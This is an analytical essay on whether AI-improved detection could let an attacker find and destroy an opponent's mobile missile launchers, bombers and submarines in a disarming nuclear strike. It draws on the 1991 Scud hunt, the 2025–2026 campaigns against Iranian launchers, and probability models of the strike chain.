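Software that fails in new conditions can often be repaired once its users see the failure. The Patriot missile-defense system could be repaired this way during the 1991 Gulf War. Sherman (2003), in *Patriot PAC-2 Development and Deployment in the Gulf War*, explains that its makers had modified an anti-aircraft system to intercept Soviet SS-21 and SS-23 missiles. Its software had not been used before against Iraqi Scuds, which broke up in flight.

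Patriot crews typically fired two interceptors at a missile but needed four for a broken-up Scud, so that at least two would attack the part with the warhead, according to Norman Friedman's history of the war, quoted by PBS. *False Alarms and False Targets*, a US Defense Department account, also describes Patriots firing at phantom targets in the first week of the war, after their radars mistook electronic noise from other American equipment for missiles.

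Engineers needed eleven software changes to deal with the Scuds, and made them quickly by peacetime standards. Raytheon, the contractor, began an earlier set of changes in June 1985 and finished and validated them in July 1986, but the Army didn't field them until July 1988. If spread evenly over the 43-day air campaign, the eleven wartime changes would have come about four days apart, whereas a nuclear missile arrives within 40 minutes of launch.

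AI can now write and test a software change in minutes or hours, and developers can adjust a pretrained detector with a handful of new images, but they first have to know that the detector is failing. In 1991, Scud attacks continued for weeks, so engineers could observe one failure and prepare for the next attack. In a disarming strike, the first proof that the software had missed a launcher might come when that launcher fires a missile.

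Even repeated combat can leave a weapon's success rate in doubt. The Army initially claimed that the Patriot had succeeded against 80 percent of the Scuds aimed at Saudi Arabia in the Gulf War. Sullivan and colleagues, in the journal Science & Global Security, note that the war provided far more experience than any test range could, under more realistic conditions, but that good technical data were lacking. Experts could still disagree afterward about whether an interceptor had hit a missile in plain view, and an attacker will have more trouble judging whether its software has overlooked a hidden truck.

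An attacker could discover a fault in its detector during a crisis, before it fires. If it is following one launcher through a human source and the detector does not flag that launcher, the attacker has found a fault in time to repair it. The opponent can limit this by saving its best disguise until it expects an attack.

### What peacetime tests can measure

Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of launchers in every peacetime test, but the opponent has prepared a disguise that would cut this to 30 percent. Against a force of 100 launchers, the detector would miss about 5 without the disguise and about 70 with it. The attacker does not know whether the disguise exists or whether the opponent would use it, and no test measures how likely that is.

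| Chance that the opponent uses the disguise | Average detection probability | Launchers missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 5 |
| 10% | 88.5% | Usually 5, otherwise 70 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 5 or 70, equally likely |

More tests would measure the 95 percent more precisely but would not fill in the first column. Intelligence might help to fill it in, but the result would be a judgment about an opponent's plans, not a measured frequency. The number can also change if the opponent learns that the attacker has trained its software on one disguise and switches to another.

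Missile tests can also miss a fault that affects every weapon, but no opponent chose that fault to defeat the test. Sensors are an intermediate case. Their owner can measure a radar's resolution or the slowest vehicle it can detect, and physics limits how much these can vary, but the opponent can still choose where to drive the launcher and what to put around it.

Physics also limits disguise. A truck that carries a 17-ton missile needs enough axles to bear the weight, and its crew must raise the missile to fire it. Detection methods that rely on such features should be harder to fool than those that rely on paint or outline, although a heavily loaded freight truck may have the same axles.

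An attacker can also ask its own engineers to play the opponent and try to deceive the software. Developers can then work on any weaknesses the engineers find, but the software may still have others that the engineers lacked the time or ideas to find.

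## What real hunts for nuclear and missile forces have shown

Several militaries have hunted for hidden launchers, submarines and bombers while the other side tried to protect them. None of these operations was a nuclear first strike, and most of the figures come from governments with an interest in the result. The operations still show better than any test range which steps of the strike chain fail in practice and how long an attacker can take to notice the failures.

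### The Scud hunt of 1991

During the 43-day air campaign of the Gulf War, a US-led coalition searched Iraq for the mobile launchers that were firing Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Satellites detected the heat of each launch, aircraft patrolled the likely launch areas with radar and infrared sensors, and special forces watched roads. The official US survey of the air campaign counted roughly 1,500 strikes on targets connected with the missiles.

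Aircrews reported destroying about 80 mobile launchers and special forces claimed around 20 more, but Iraq probably had only a few dozen. The survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any, because what they hit may have been decoys, tanker trucks or other vehicles that looked like launchers on sensors.

Most attempts failed in the minutes after a launch. Patrolling aircrews saw a missile rise on 42 occasions but located the launcher precisely enough to attack it on only eight. Iraqi crews had learned to spend little time in the open and drove off soon after firing. A bomb would have wrecked almost any launcher it hit, so more powerful or more accurate weapons would not have helped much.

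The hunt may still have protected people. Iraq's missile launches fell from about five a day in the first ten days to roughly one a day after that, probably in part because crews were hiding from aircraft. Keeping launchers in hiding helps a good deal in a conventional war, but it helps much less when the attacker is trying to disarm a nuclear-armed state, because the launchers can fire later.

### Cold War tracking

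In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green argue that scholars have been too pessimistic about hunts for submarines and mobile missiles. In their account, the United States built substantial intelligence capabilities for tracking these forces during and after the Cold War, and those capabilities worked better than most outsiders believed.

The case for reliable detection is stronger for submarines. Seabed microphones gave a rough position, and patrol aircraft or an attack submarine then closed in. In 1978 the US submarine Batfish followed a Soviet missile submarine in the Atlantic for 44 days. Batfish had earlier lost the same submarine in a storm and found it again with help from a patrol aircraft. The Soviet submarine was noisy by later standards. A disarming strike would also have required the US Navy to follow every Soviet missile submarine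 at sea at once, and a storm at the time of the strike could have broken contact.

To find Soviet mobile missiles, the United States relied on satellites, intercepted radio signals and growing knowledge of how the missile units operated. It never launched a strike, so there is no count of the launchers these methods would have missed. Crews on routine peacetime exercises also had less reason to keep radio silence or change their habits than crews expecting an attack.

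Long and Green's argument suggests that the Scud hunt understates what a well-prepared attacker can do. Soviet missiles were a top intelligence priority for decades, but Iraqi launchers became one only shortly before the Gulf War. Israel's campaigns against Iran are a fairer test because Israel had spent years preparing for them.

### Israel's hunt in June 2025

Israel attacked Iran on June 13, 2025, and the fighting ended with a ceasefire on June 24. Israeli military sources told The Jerusalem Post that Iran had about 400 ballistic missile launchers before the war.

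FPRI's *Rising Lion's Air Offensive*, an account based on open sources, describes an opening attack by some 200 Israeli fighter aircraft on more than 100 targets, including air defenses and senior commanders. Armed drones then stayed constantly over the relevant parts of Iran, where they found and struck numerous mobile launchers, some when their crews were about to fire. Israel lost no crewed aircraft.

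Israel could hunt Iran's missile launchers from the air because Iran's air defenses had failed. Iran kept many of its launchers in underground bases, but crews had to bring them out to fire. *Shallow Ramparts* (Lair 2025) explains that Israeli aircraft could therefore hit launchers as they emerged and bomb the tunnel entrances to trap the rest. Israel could watch a limited number of entrances instead of searching the whole country. *Race to the Bottom* (2026), by the missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann in Missile Matters, calls this arguably the first air campaign to succeed against mobile launchers on a large scale.

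The number of launchers destroyed is less certain. On June 16, the IDF (2025), the Israeli military, announced that it had destroyed more than 120, or a third of Iran's force. Three days later, The Jerusalem Post (2025) put the figure at close to half and suggested that the earlier claim might have been too optimistic. Other Israeli officials were already saying two-thirds. According to Atashjameh (2025), in *Ballistic Missile Launchers*, those officials were counting launchers "neutralized", which can include undamaged launchers stuck in a tunnel.

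The estimates differ partly because Israel kept destroying launchers after June 16. But officials still disagreed late in the war. The Israeli military later estimated that about 200 launchers had been destroyed, which is half of 400. Two-thirds would be about 267. Trapped launchers could account for the difference of about 67, though no official has published a breakdown.

If the estimates of about half on June 19 and about 200 at the end are both roughly right, the last five days of the war added little to the losses. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) noted that Iran's missile attacks continued despite the claimed losses. Lair estimates that Iran fired about 500 missiles at Israel, of which 50 to 60 hit the ground. Israel's defenses coped partly because the salvos were smaller than Iran's largest attack in 2024.

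Israel could get this benefit without destroying every launcher. The Jerusalem Post described a likely tipping point at 50 to 70 percent damage, beyond which Iran could launch only 10 to 30 missiles at a time and defenders could more easily shoot them all down. If a salvo of 10 missiles carried nuclear warheads, even one getting through would be a catastrophe.

Iran then replaced its losses. Eight months later, Israel estimated the force at about 470 launchers. If 200 had survived the June war, Iran had added 270, or about 34 a month. Atashjameh had warned in October 2025 that Iran could do this, because it builds many of its launchers on ordinary commercial trucks and makes the parts at separate sites. The higher number could also mean that Israel destroyed fewer launchers in June than it thought.

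### Bombers in the open

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine struck Russian bombers with small drones hidden in trucks. Drivers parked the trucks near air bases thousands of kilometers apart, the roofs opened, and 117 drones flew out, according to Ukraine. At least one truck caught fire before it could launch its drones.

Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. US officials estimated that the drones hit about 20 and destroyed about 10, and outside analysts used satellite photographs to confirm roughly a dozen losses. The operation lasted a few hours but took more than a year to prepare. CSIS's *Air Superiority in the Twenty-First Century* notes that an attacker cannot repeat such an operation without rebuilding the networks that made it possible.

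Automated recognition seems to have played a small part. Ukraine's security service said pilots flew the drones remotely, and that some drones that lost their signal used AI to continue along a planned route. Some reports added that developers had trained the software on old bombers in a Ukrainian aviation museum. Even if all of this is accurate, commercial satellite images had already shown where the bombers were, so the software only had to help a drone reach a large, motionless aircraft of a known type at a known base.

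The attack is therefore good evidence that bombers parked in the open are vulnerable even to an enemy with no long-range missiles, but it shows little about how well an attacker could find bombers that have scattered or taken off. Ukraine had video of many of the hits, yet its count was about twice the American one, because an aircraft can be hit without being destroyed.

### Fast losses and a plateau in 2026

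The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and the main fighting lasted about 40 days. Together they carried out around 30,000 attacks, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Iran's launchers were among the most important targets from the start.

The Irish Times' *The hunt for Iran’s ballistic missile crews*, a Financial Times article from the second week, describes a typical hunt. Inside a tunnel, a crew loaded a missile and entered its flight data, which could take as little as an hour. The launcher then drove out to a prepared site, where the crew needed about 10 minutes to set up and fire. Crews who expected the enemy to be watching those sites used fields and roadsides instead. Steadying the truck and repeating some of the calculations there could take as much as 30 minutes more.

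Drones overhead had that long to find the launcher before it fired. Once it fired, satellites detected the heat and passed the position to drones, fighter aircraft or missile units around the Gulf, while the crew raced to hide a vehicle up to 20 meters long. The attackers collapsed some tunnel entrances and apparently left others open to watch them. Iran responded by hiding launchers around the countryside in barns, in thickets and under bridges. Trucks bringing new missiles could still reveal these hiding places.

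The attackers reported very quick results. Israel Hayom (2026) reported on March 6 that Israel had flown about 2,600 sorties and dropped some 6,500 munitions, and that its military believed more than 60 percent of the launchers were out of action, either destroyed or unusable. *Iran Has One-Third of Its Missile Launchers Left, IDF Assesses* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) reported that on March 11 Israel's chief of staff put the share destroyed at roughly two-thirds.

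Bloomberg reported on March 13 that a week of intensive strikes had barely changed the Israeli estimate, and that two Western assessments also stood at 60 percent. The Express Tribune's *Iran’s missile launcher numbers hold steady despite US, Israeli strikes* (2026), which summarizes the report, attributes this to the difficulty of tracking small vehicles across a very large country, parts of which were still dangerous for aircraft. Iranian crews were also changing their tactics.

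Israeli officers gave different estimates of the total. In mid-March, one senior source said Israel had destroyed or neutralized 75 percent of the 470 launchers, and four days later another said about 60 percent, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). The newspaper also describes an area near water infrastructure that had been quiet for most of the first three weeks until a missile team came out of it and fired at Israel.

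The plateau matters more for counterforce than the first week does. If the attackers had kept destroying 60 percent of the remaining launchers every week, about five of the 470 would have been left after five weeks (0.4^5 × 470). Every published estimate from that point in the war is far higher. The launchers that survived the first week were evidently the ones in deeper tunnels, in better hiding places or with more careful crews, so another week of the same methods achieved much less.

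### How the estimated survivors multiplied

In early April, CNN's *US intelligence assesses Iran maintains significant missile launching capability, sources say* (Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues) reported that US intelligence believed about half of Iran's launchers were intact. Israeli officials told CNN that only 20 to 25 percent were operational. A Pentagon spokesman called the report "completely wrong", but later leaks gave higher estimates. *U.S. Intelligence Says Iran Can Outlast Trump’s Hormuz Blockade for Months* (Strobel, Hudson and Nakashima, 2026) cited a US official who said in May that Iran still had about 75 percent of its prewar mobile launchers. A few days later, a New York Times report, republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer as *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), put the figure at about 70 percent.

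The table converts these shares into numbers of launchers, using the Israeli prewar figure of 470 throughout. US agencies may have started from a different total, so the last column is only a rough guide.

| Date in 2026 | Who made the estimate | Reported share | Launchers left out of 470 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 6 | Israeli military | More than 60% neutralized | Fewer than 188 |
| March 11 | Israeli chief of staff | Two-thirds destroyed | 157 |
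| Mid-March | Two senior Israeli sources | 75% or 60% destroyed or neutralized | 118 or 188 |
| Early April | Israeli officials | 20–25% operational | 94–118 |
| Early April | US intelligence | About half intact | 235 |
| April 17 | Israeli military | About 60% destroyed | 188 |
| Early May | US official | About 75% retained | 353 |
| May 12 | US intelligence | About 70% still fielded | 329 |

The April 17 figure comes from i24NEWS's *Senior IDF official*. By that figure, Israel's official estimate after the whole campaign was about the same as at the end of the first week.

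Damage assessment should settle such disagreements, but this step of the strike chain is hard here because overhead photographs show the crater at a tunnel mouth and not the launcher behind it. Iran's deep and redundant tunnels made a full assessment during the campaign nearly impossible, according to Small Wars Journal's *Intel Suggests Iran’s Missiles Aren’t Gone* (2026). Analysts then have to decide how to count launchers that are out of sight and unusable.

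Britzky and colleagues report that Israel's count of surviving launchers left out buried and inaccessible ones, while the US count may have included them. This difference can greatly change the estimate of how many launchers survived.

| Condition of the launcher | Number | Out of action today? | Still in Iran's inventory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrecked | 140 | Yes | No |
| Undamaged behind a blocked entrance | 120 | Yes | Yes |
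| Damaged but repairable | 30 | Yes | Yes |
| Ready to use | 180 | No | Yes |
| Total | 470 | 290 (62%) | 330 (70%) |

Two officials could truthfully report on the same day that 62 percent of these launchers were out of action and that Iran had kept 70 percent of them, because a launcher can be out of action and still be in Iran's possession. The Jerusalem Post (2026) reported figures similar to the first, with fewer than 180 of about 470 launchers operational and the rest severely damaged, destroyed or disabled inside collapsed tunnels.

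A blocked launcher can also return to use. US commanders had too few bunker-busting bombs to destroy whole underground sites, partly because they were saving some for a possible war in Asia, so they chose to seal many of the entrances instead, the New York Times reported. Iran dug them out, and by early May US agencies believed it had regained access to about 90 percent of its underground storage and launch sites, including 30 of the 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz. If Iran freed all 120 blocked launchers in the example, the number ready for use would rise from 180 to 300 with no new vehicles.

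But digging out buried launchers does not explain the whole increase. If the American estimate of half in early April already included them, clearing the tunnels could not have raised it to 70 or 75 percent in May. The increase is roughly 94 to 118 launchers, and a month of production at the pace Iran seems to have managed between the two wars would supply only about 34. The rest must come from repairs, a different way of counting, or analysts correcting a mistake. A mistake would be the most worrying explanation for anyone planning a disarming strike.

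Decoys distort the count in the other direction, because an attacker who destroys a dummy launcher records a kill when the opponent has lost no real launcher. If 30 of the 140 wrecks in the example were dummies, Iran would have 30 more launchers than the attacker believed. There is no public figure for decoy launchers in Iran, but FPRI notes that two F-14 fighters Israel hit at a Tehran airport in 2025 were unserviceable or dummies. Attackers may also count one launcher twice if two aircraft report it.

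Estimates of the missiles themselves have changed even more. In early April, Israeli ministers heard that Iran had 300 to 400 ballistic missiles left, according to Ynet's *US intelligence*. In November, the Wall Street Journal reported a US estimate of 1,500 to 2,500, as summarized in Israel National News' *US intelligence* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce 50 ballistic missiles a month, despite US-Israeli strikes* cites an estimate that Iran can build about 50 a month. Seven months at that rate would bring the April figure to 650 to 750, at most half the low end of the November range. The ministers' figure was therefore probably much too low, unless it left out missiles that Iran could not reach at the time.

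US agencies have low confidence in the November range, and it counts missiles, not launchers, so it does not update the May figures. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* quotes Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, on the difficulty of such estimates: "it can be extremely low confidence even with all the classified information". *Has Iran's surviving missile arsenal changed Trump's war calculations?* (Stephen, 2026) presents the surviving missiles as one reason for caution in Washington about resuming the strikes.

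### What a drop in firing reveals

During the war, US officials often measured success by how much less Iran was firing. CSIS's *Epic Fury* (2026) quotes the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said within the first week that ballistic missile launches were down 86 percent. Hoffmann reports that the United Arab Emirates detected 165 ballistic missiles in the first two days, then 9, 12 and 3 on the next three days. He thought the loss of launchers was very likely the cause of the drop.

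The loss of launchers was probably one of several causes of the 86 percent fall in Iranian missile launches. If launches had fallen in proportion to launchers, Iran would have had about 66 of its 470 launchers left, far fewer than even Israel estimated. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggested at the time that Iran might be preserving its launchers by slowing down and using more drones. Strikes on commanders and communications would also have made large salvos harder to organize. By the time Israel counted fewer than 180 working launchers, Iranian missile fire was rising again.

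A drop in missile fire benefits the people under attack, whatever the reason for it. But it is a poor measure of how many launchers survive, because crews stop firing when they are hiding as well as when they have been killed. An attacker in a nuclear war could not use this measure at all. The opponent's mobile missiles would not have been firing before the strike, and if none were fired in the first hour afterward, that might only mean that a leader had not yet given the order.

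### From Iran to a nuclear strike

The Iranian campaigns show that an attacker who controls the sky can now destroy large numbers of mobile launchers. Even if Iran kept 75 percent of its launchers in 2026, it lost more than 100, whereas in the 1991 Scud hunt the coalition could not prove that its aircraft had destroyed any. Analysts who still cite the Scud hunt as proof that such searches are hopeless are out of date.

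But the attackers in Iran had advantages that a nuclear first strike would not allow. Their drones could circle over Iranian territory for weeks. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* reports that US aircraft flew with few limitations after the first days and could switch to cheap bombs. IISS (2026) lists the 2025 operations against Iranian launchers among the region's notable drone successes, but most of its evidence on drones comes from wars in relatively lightly defended airspace. An attacker would first have to fight for similar freedom to fly over Russia, and the fighting would warn every launcher crew.

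Iran also had to expose its launchers repeatedly. It had fired at least 789 ballistic missiles by March 13, an average of 1.7 for each of its 470 launchers. Every launch revealed a position, and every reload needed a truck or a trip back to a tunnel. A nuclear launcher needs to fire only once, so by the time a launch reveals its position, the attacker has already failed to stop it.

The opening hours of these campaigns most closely resemble a disarming strike, and they are the least encouraging part of the record. In 2026 the attackers achieved surprise, killed Iran's supreme leader and struck from positions they had been preparing for months. Iran still fired 165 ballistic missiles at a single country in the first two days. Israel claimed to have destroyed only a third of Iran's launchers after three days of strikes in 2025.

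Some differences would favor a nuclear attacker. A nuclear warhead can destroy a launcher several kilometers away, while a drone has to hit it or drop a bomb very near it. Knowing which valley a launcher was in might therefore be enough for a nuclear planner, though it would have helped an Israeli pilot little. Warheads would also do far more damage to a tunnel entrance than conventional bombs did, and the attacker would not hold them back for a later war. Iran has more than twice as many launchers as Russia's 198 intercontinental launchers, so an attacker could assign more sensors to each Russian one, although it would have to search a country about ten times the size of Iran.

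The attacker would probably be better prepared too. A government that might one day risk its cities on such a strike would have reason to spend decades and enormous sums preparing for it, as Long and Green say the United States did. But a nuclear-armed opponent would prepare just as seriously, whereas Iran built its launchers from commercial trucks under sanctions, and its air defenses had been failing since 2024.

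The largest difference between that war and a nuclear strike is how much error the attacker can tolerate. Even by their own most favorable estimate, Israel and the United States missed at least a fifth of the launchers. They revised their figures for months and kept fighting behind missile defenses. Blocking tunnels was a reasonable second-best result in that war, because a launcher trapped for two weeks could not fire during that time. After a nuclear strike, a trapped crew would be digging out to launch a thermonuclear warhead, and the attacker would have to know within minutes which tunnels still held one.

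### What AI contributed in Iran

AI clearly helped the attackers handle targets faster. The US military was already using the Maven Smart System widely, and Mohan (2026), a study of the two air campaigns by a retired Indian air vice marshal, describes AI's growing influence on both planning and execution. This evidence does not show how many launchers software found.

Accounts of the hunt mostly credit factors other than automated detection. Hoffmann points to prewar intelligence about storage bases and dispersal routes, and to the large number of drones overhead. The Financial Times describes constant watch over tunnel exits, satellites that detected the heat of a launch, and supply trucks that led to a hiding place. Software may have helped with each of these, for example by flagging a vehicle in hours of drone video before a tired analyst noticed it. But a launcher driving out of a known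 missile tunnel is easy to classify even without a neural network.

To measure AI's share, an outsider would need to know what first drew attention to each launcher and how many false alarms there were. Neither government has published this information or said how often strikes hit something other than a launcher, such as a school in Minab. The launchers that escaped are just as important. An attacker can now check old images of places where a launcher later emerged, such as the site near the water infrastructure, to see whether the software missed it while it was in view.

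The plateau gives a rough idea of where better software would have helped. It might have found more launchers in thickets or under netting, but not those inside mountains. Israeli officers also worried about bad weather and about having no aircraft close enough to respond in time. Two of the CNN report's sources named Iran's ability to go underground as a primary reason it had not lost more launchers.

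The wars have also produced a large collection of real images of launchers whose crews were trying to hide them, which developers lacked in 2019. Detectors trained on these images should get better at finding Iranian launchers, and perhaps others of similar shape. But Iran has also learned which hiding places worked, and every other state with mobile missiles has been able to watch.

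## Combining the steps: what limits a disarming strike

In Iran, some launchers stayed in tunnels where no drone could see them, and others drove away before an aircraft could attack. A launcher survives if any step fails, so the chance of destroying it is the product of the chances of success at each step.

Suppose an attacker is hunting a launcher that has left its garrison, with these probabilities:

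- 0.7 that sensors have the launcher in view
- 0.8 that software and analysts classify it correctly
- 0.6 that the track stays unbroken until the weapon lands
- 0.9 that the weapon arrives, works and destroys the launcher

The probabilities are illustrative, and each is conditional on success at the earlier steps. Their product is 0.30, so on average 70 of 100 launchers would survive, even though the attacker is more likely than not to succeed at each step.

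| Improvement | Chance of destroying one launcher | Survivors of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 70 |
| Perfect delivery | 0.34 | 66 |
| Perfect classification | 0.38 | 62 |
| Every launcher in view | 0.43 | 57 |
| Perfect tracking | 0.50 | 50 |
| Perfect classification and tracking | 0.63 | 37 |

Better image software would most directly improve classification, but even if classification were perfect, the opponent would lose only about eight more launchers. AI would matter more if it helped with several steps, for example by also pointing the sensors and linking successive sightings. If it raised each of the first three steps to 0.95, the product would be 0.77, which is higher than making any one step perfect could achieve.

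Even with a 0.99 chance of destroying each launcher, an attacker attempting a disarming strike against 100 launchers would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all (0.99^100). Reaching 0.99 per launcher would require a success rate of about 0.9975 at each of the four steps. Horowitz and colleagues similarly argue that the hurdle to using AI to track an opponent's arsenal in real time is tracking all of its mobile systems quickly enough to affect the decision to strike.

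### The weakest step and the most uncertain one

The weakest step, which has the lowest probability of success, may not be the most uncertain one, whose probability has the widest plausible range.

In the example, tracking is the weakest step at 0.6. The attacker might know this figure fairly well, because it can calculate satellite passes, map the roads and practice tracking its own trucks. Classification looks better at 0.8, but that figure could fall sharply if the opponent has a disguise the attacker has never seen.

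| Step | Best estimate | Plausible range | Launchers destroyed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 | 25 to 35 |
| Classification | 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.95 | 11 to 36 |

Spending money on tracking would raise the average result most, because tracking has the most room to improve. But most of the uncertainty about the result comes from classification, and better tracking would not remove it.

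A defender can exploit this doubt. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu describes China's deterrent as resting on "first strike uncertainty", which means keeping an opponent from being confident that a disarming strike would succeed completely. By this logic, a state that expects to lose most of its launchers may still be safe if the attacker cannot tell whether zero or 20 would survive. Wu adds that the uncertainty has to be high enough to deter, and nobody can say exactly how high that is.

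### Shared causes of failure

The 37 percent figure holds only if errors are not correlated across launchers. The table compares two strikes that both destroy 95 percent of launchers on average. In the second strike, there is a 1-in-20 chance that the whole force has an effective disguise. Each launcher's chance of being destroyed is 0.99 without the disguise and 0.19 with it.

| | Independent fates | Shared disguise |
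|---|---|---|
| Average number of survivors | 5 | 5 |
| Usual result | 1 to 10 survivors | About 1 survivor |
| Chance that none survive | 0.6% | 35% |
| Chance that more than 20 survive | Practically zero | 5% |

Correlation makes both disaster and complete success more likely, so multiplying the launchers' individual probabilities as if they were independent can exaggerate how hard a disarming strike is. If all 100 launchers either survived or were destroyed together, a 0.99 chance of destroying each would also be a 0.99 chance of destroying them all. The attacker's confidence would then depend entirely on its estimate of one shared risk. If the chance of an effective disguise were 1 in 4 instead of 1 in 20, about 81 launchers would survive in a quarter of such strikes.

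One cause can also make several steps fail for the same launcher. Suppose half of the launchers are in open country, where the chance that a launcher is in view and the chance that it is tracked without a break are both 0.9. The rest are in mountains, where the chances are 0.5 and 0.3. The averages are still 0.7 and 0.6, but the first attack now destroys about 35 launchers instead of 30, because the launchers that are easy to see are also easy to track. About 45 of the 65 survivors are in the mountains. A second attack with the same sensors would destroy only about 17 more, compared with 23 if the success rate had stayed the same. The plateau in Iranian losses after the first week may have had a similar cause.

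### Two models of China's surviving missiles

Wu, a former missile engineer, built the model to assess China's ability to retaliate in the face of past Soviet and American threats. CSIS later used it to simulate a US strike on China's 2025 forces and on its projected 2035 forces.

The model assumes that in a crisis China would move its mobile intercontinental missiles from garrisons to underground sites, which gives US sensors several chances to detect them. CSIS derived its detection probabilities from Wu's study and took missile accuracy and silo hardness from other published work. For 2035, it assumed that every mobile missile brigade now deployed or in development would have its full number of launchers.

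| Target | Forces of 2025 | Forces of the 2030s |
|---|---|---|
| Silos | None expected to survive | At most 2 to 3 missiles, even with every new silo loaded |
| Mobile launchers, low alert | Very low survival | Very low, unless China changes how it disperses them |
| Mobile launchers, high alert | Markedly better | At most 22 launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads |

The silo estimate holds only if the weapons are very effective. CSIS expects China to have 350 new silo launchers by the 2030s, so leaving two or three would mean destroying more than 99 percent of them. If the attacker aimed two warheads at each silo, and each warhead had an independent 0.80 chance of destroying it, about 14 of the 350 would survive. To leave only two, the attacker would need warheads with a chance of about 0.92 each, or more warheads per silo.

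Aiming two warheads at each of China's 350 new silos would take 700 warheads. CSIS points out that the United States would have to hold back about half of its deployed arsenal to deter Russia. Under the former New START limit of 1,550 warheads, that would leave 775 for China, and only 75 for all Chinese targets other than the new silos.

The estimate for mobile launchers depends much more on detection. A launcher on its way to an underground site has to escape notice every time there is an opportunity to detect it, so a moderate change in the chance of detection at each opportunity compounds. The next table uses illustrative values for 100 launchers and three opportunities.

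| Chance of detection each time | Never detected, if the opportunities are independent | Never detected, if what hides a launcher once always hides it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34 | 70 |
| 50% | 13 | 50 |
| 70% | 3 | 30 |

The number of undetected launchers rises from 3 under the assumptions most favorable to the attacker to 70 under the least favorable. Public evidence is not enough to determine which row is right for US satellites over China, or how independent the opportunities are. The figure of 22 surviving launchers is therefore one result from a wide range, and CSIS itself makes it conditional on US surveillance continuing to improve.

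The assumption about underground sites also favors the attacker, because a sighting of a parked launcher stays accurate. The warhead estimate depends on other assumptions, including cautious ones about whether Chinese warheads would work. If each of the 22 launchers carried three warheads and 90 percent of them worked, China would have about 59 warheads left instead of fewer than 30.

The low-alert results largely reflect how China chooses to run its forces. The Belfer Center's *Merits of Uncertainty*, which summarizes a seminar by Wu, says China puts political control ahead of survivability and relies partly on the taboo against using nuclear weapons. A government can change such policies much faster than it can replace missiles. Despite its bleak numbers for China, CSIS concludes that limiting damage through a first strike "remains a very difficult mission".

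### Striking before the launchers leave

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a large lead in AI could eventually overcome these difficulties. In an earlier blog post, Pimpale considers a surprise attack in peacetime the most feasible kind of disarming strike, when silos, garrisons, airfields and ports are all known targets and only a few submarines at sea remain to be found.

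Such an attack would skip most of the steps whose probabilities are multiplied. The attacker would not have to search for or track a launcher in its garage, so the chance of destroying it would rise from 0.30 to about 0.90 in the example, or 0.99 with two weapons that fail independently. The attacker would still have to find the submarines, hit the silos before their missiles left, and intercept any missiles that survived.

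AI contributes mainly as cheap engineering labor. Pimpale uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the cost of an extra weapon with the opponent's cost of neutralizing it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, missile defense is a losing investment. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the opponent's missile still cost $1 million, missile defense would become a good investment. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead could build what it needs in two to five years.

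The argument is correct about forces in garrison, and for China much of it holds without any advance in AI. CSIS already finds that almost none of China's land-based nuclear forces would survive a peacetime strike. The argument's other premises are harder to defend.

### Eight submarines instead of 100 launchers

Destroying every target is much easier when there are fewer hidden targets. Pimpale estimates that eight or nine US missile submarines are normally at sea. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each target, it would have a 66 percent chance of destroying all of eight submarines, compared with 0.6 percent for all of 100 launchers. But missing a submarine is far worse than missing a launcher, because one submarine could carry up to 160 warheads, with eight on each of 20 missiles.

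There is currently no evidence that an attacker could reach 0.95. Pimpale accepts that no country can find all of another's submarines today and that no single method would be decisive. Pimpale proposes supplementing radar satellites, which miss slow, deep submarines, with lidar satellites. Lidar times the reflection of laser pulses and might detect even a stationary submarine within 200 meters of the surface.

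Lidar cannot see through cloud or sea ice. If each of eight widely scattered submarines had a 50 percent chance of clear sky above it, all eight would be under clear sky at once only 0.4 percent of the time, or about 34 hours a year. Underwater drones would therefore have to follow each submarine from one sighting to the next, so the strike would again depend on tracking.

China's submarines are a much easier target. CSIS says China keeps one of its six missile submarines on patrol at all times, and that these submarines are about 100 times noisier than American or Russian ones. It expects US and allied forces to confine them during a crisis to protected waters from which their missiles could not reach most of the United States. That would not destroy them, however, and Pimpale quotes a retired senior US Navy intelligence officer who in 2018 denied that the United States could find Chinese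 missile submarines with high certainty at the start of a crisis.

### Ten minutes of warning

Pimpale's timing is plausible. A missile fired on a low path from a submarine near the coast could reach targets 3,000 kilometers inland in about 10 minutes, while Lieber and Press estimated in 2006 that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to respond. Fetter and Sankaran's US figures also support this timing. If the president has to give the order nine minutes before impact, a 10-minute flight leaves one minute after launch, and the satellites need about that long to detect the missile.

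But the attacker also has to land enough warheads in those minutes. The plan Lieber and Press drew up for an attack on Russia had 799 aim points and 2,890 warheads, and it assigned many targets to land-based missiles that would arrive after the first wave. More accurate weapons would reduce the number of warheads needed but not the number of targets.

Orbital weapons might give even less warning. In *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems*, Wright and Fetter (2026) analyze weapons that enter orbit but come down before completing a full circle. One launched from Russia could reach Washington in about 18.5 minutes instead of 30, which would cut leaders' response time from roughly 20 minutes to 10. They judge that this would still leave enough time to order retaliation.

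However, the silo missiles might not all escape. US doctrine requires both satellites and radar to detect an attack before the president can launch these missiles on warning. In Wright and Fetter's timeline, radar detects an orbital attack about five minutes before impact. By Fetter and Sankaran's figure, that is four minutes too late to launch the missiles. Retaliation would then depend more on submarines.

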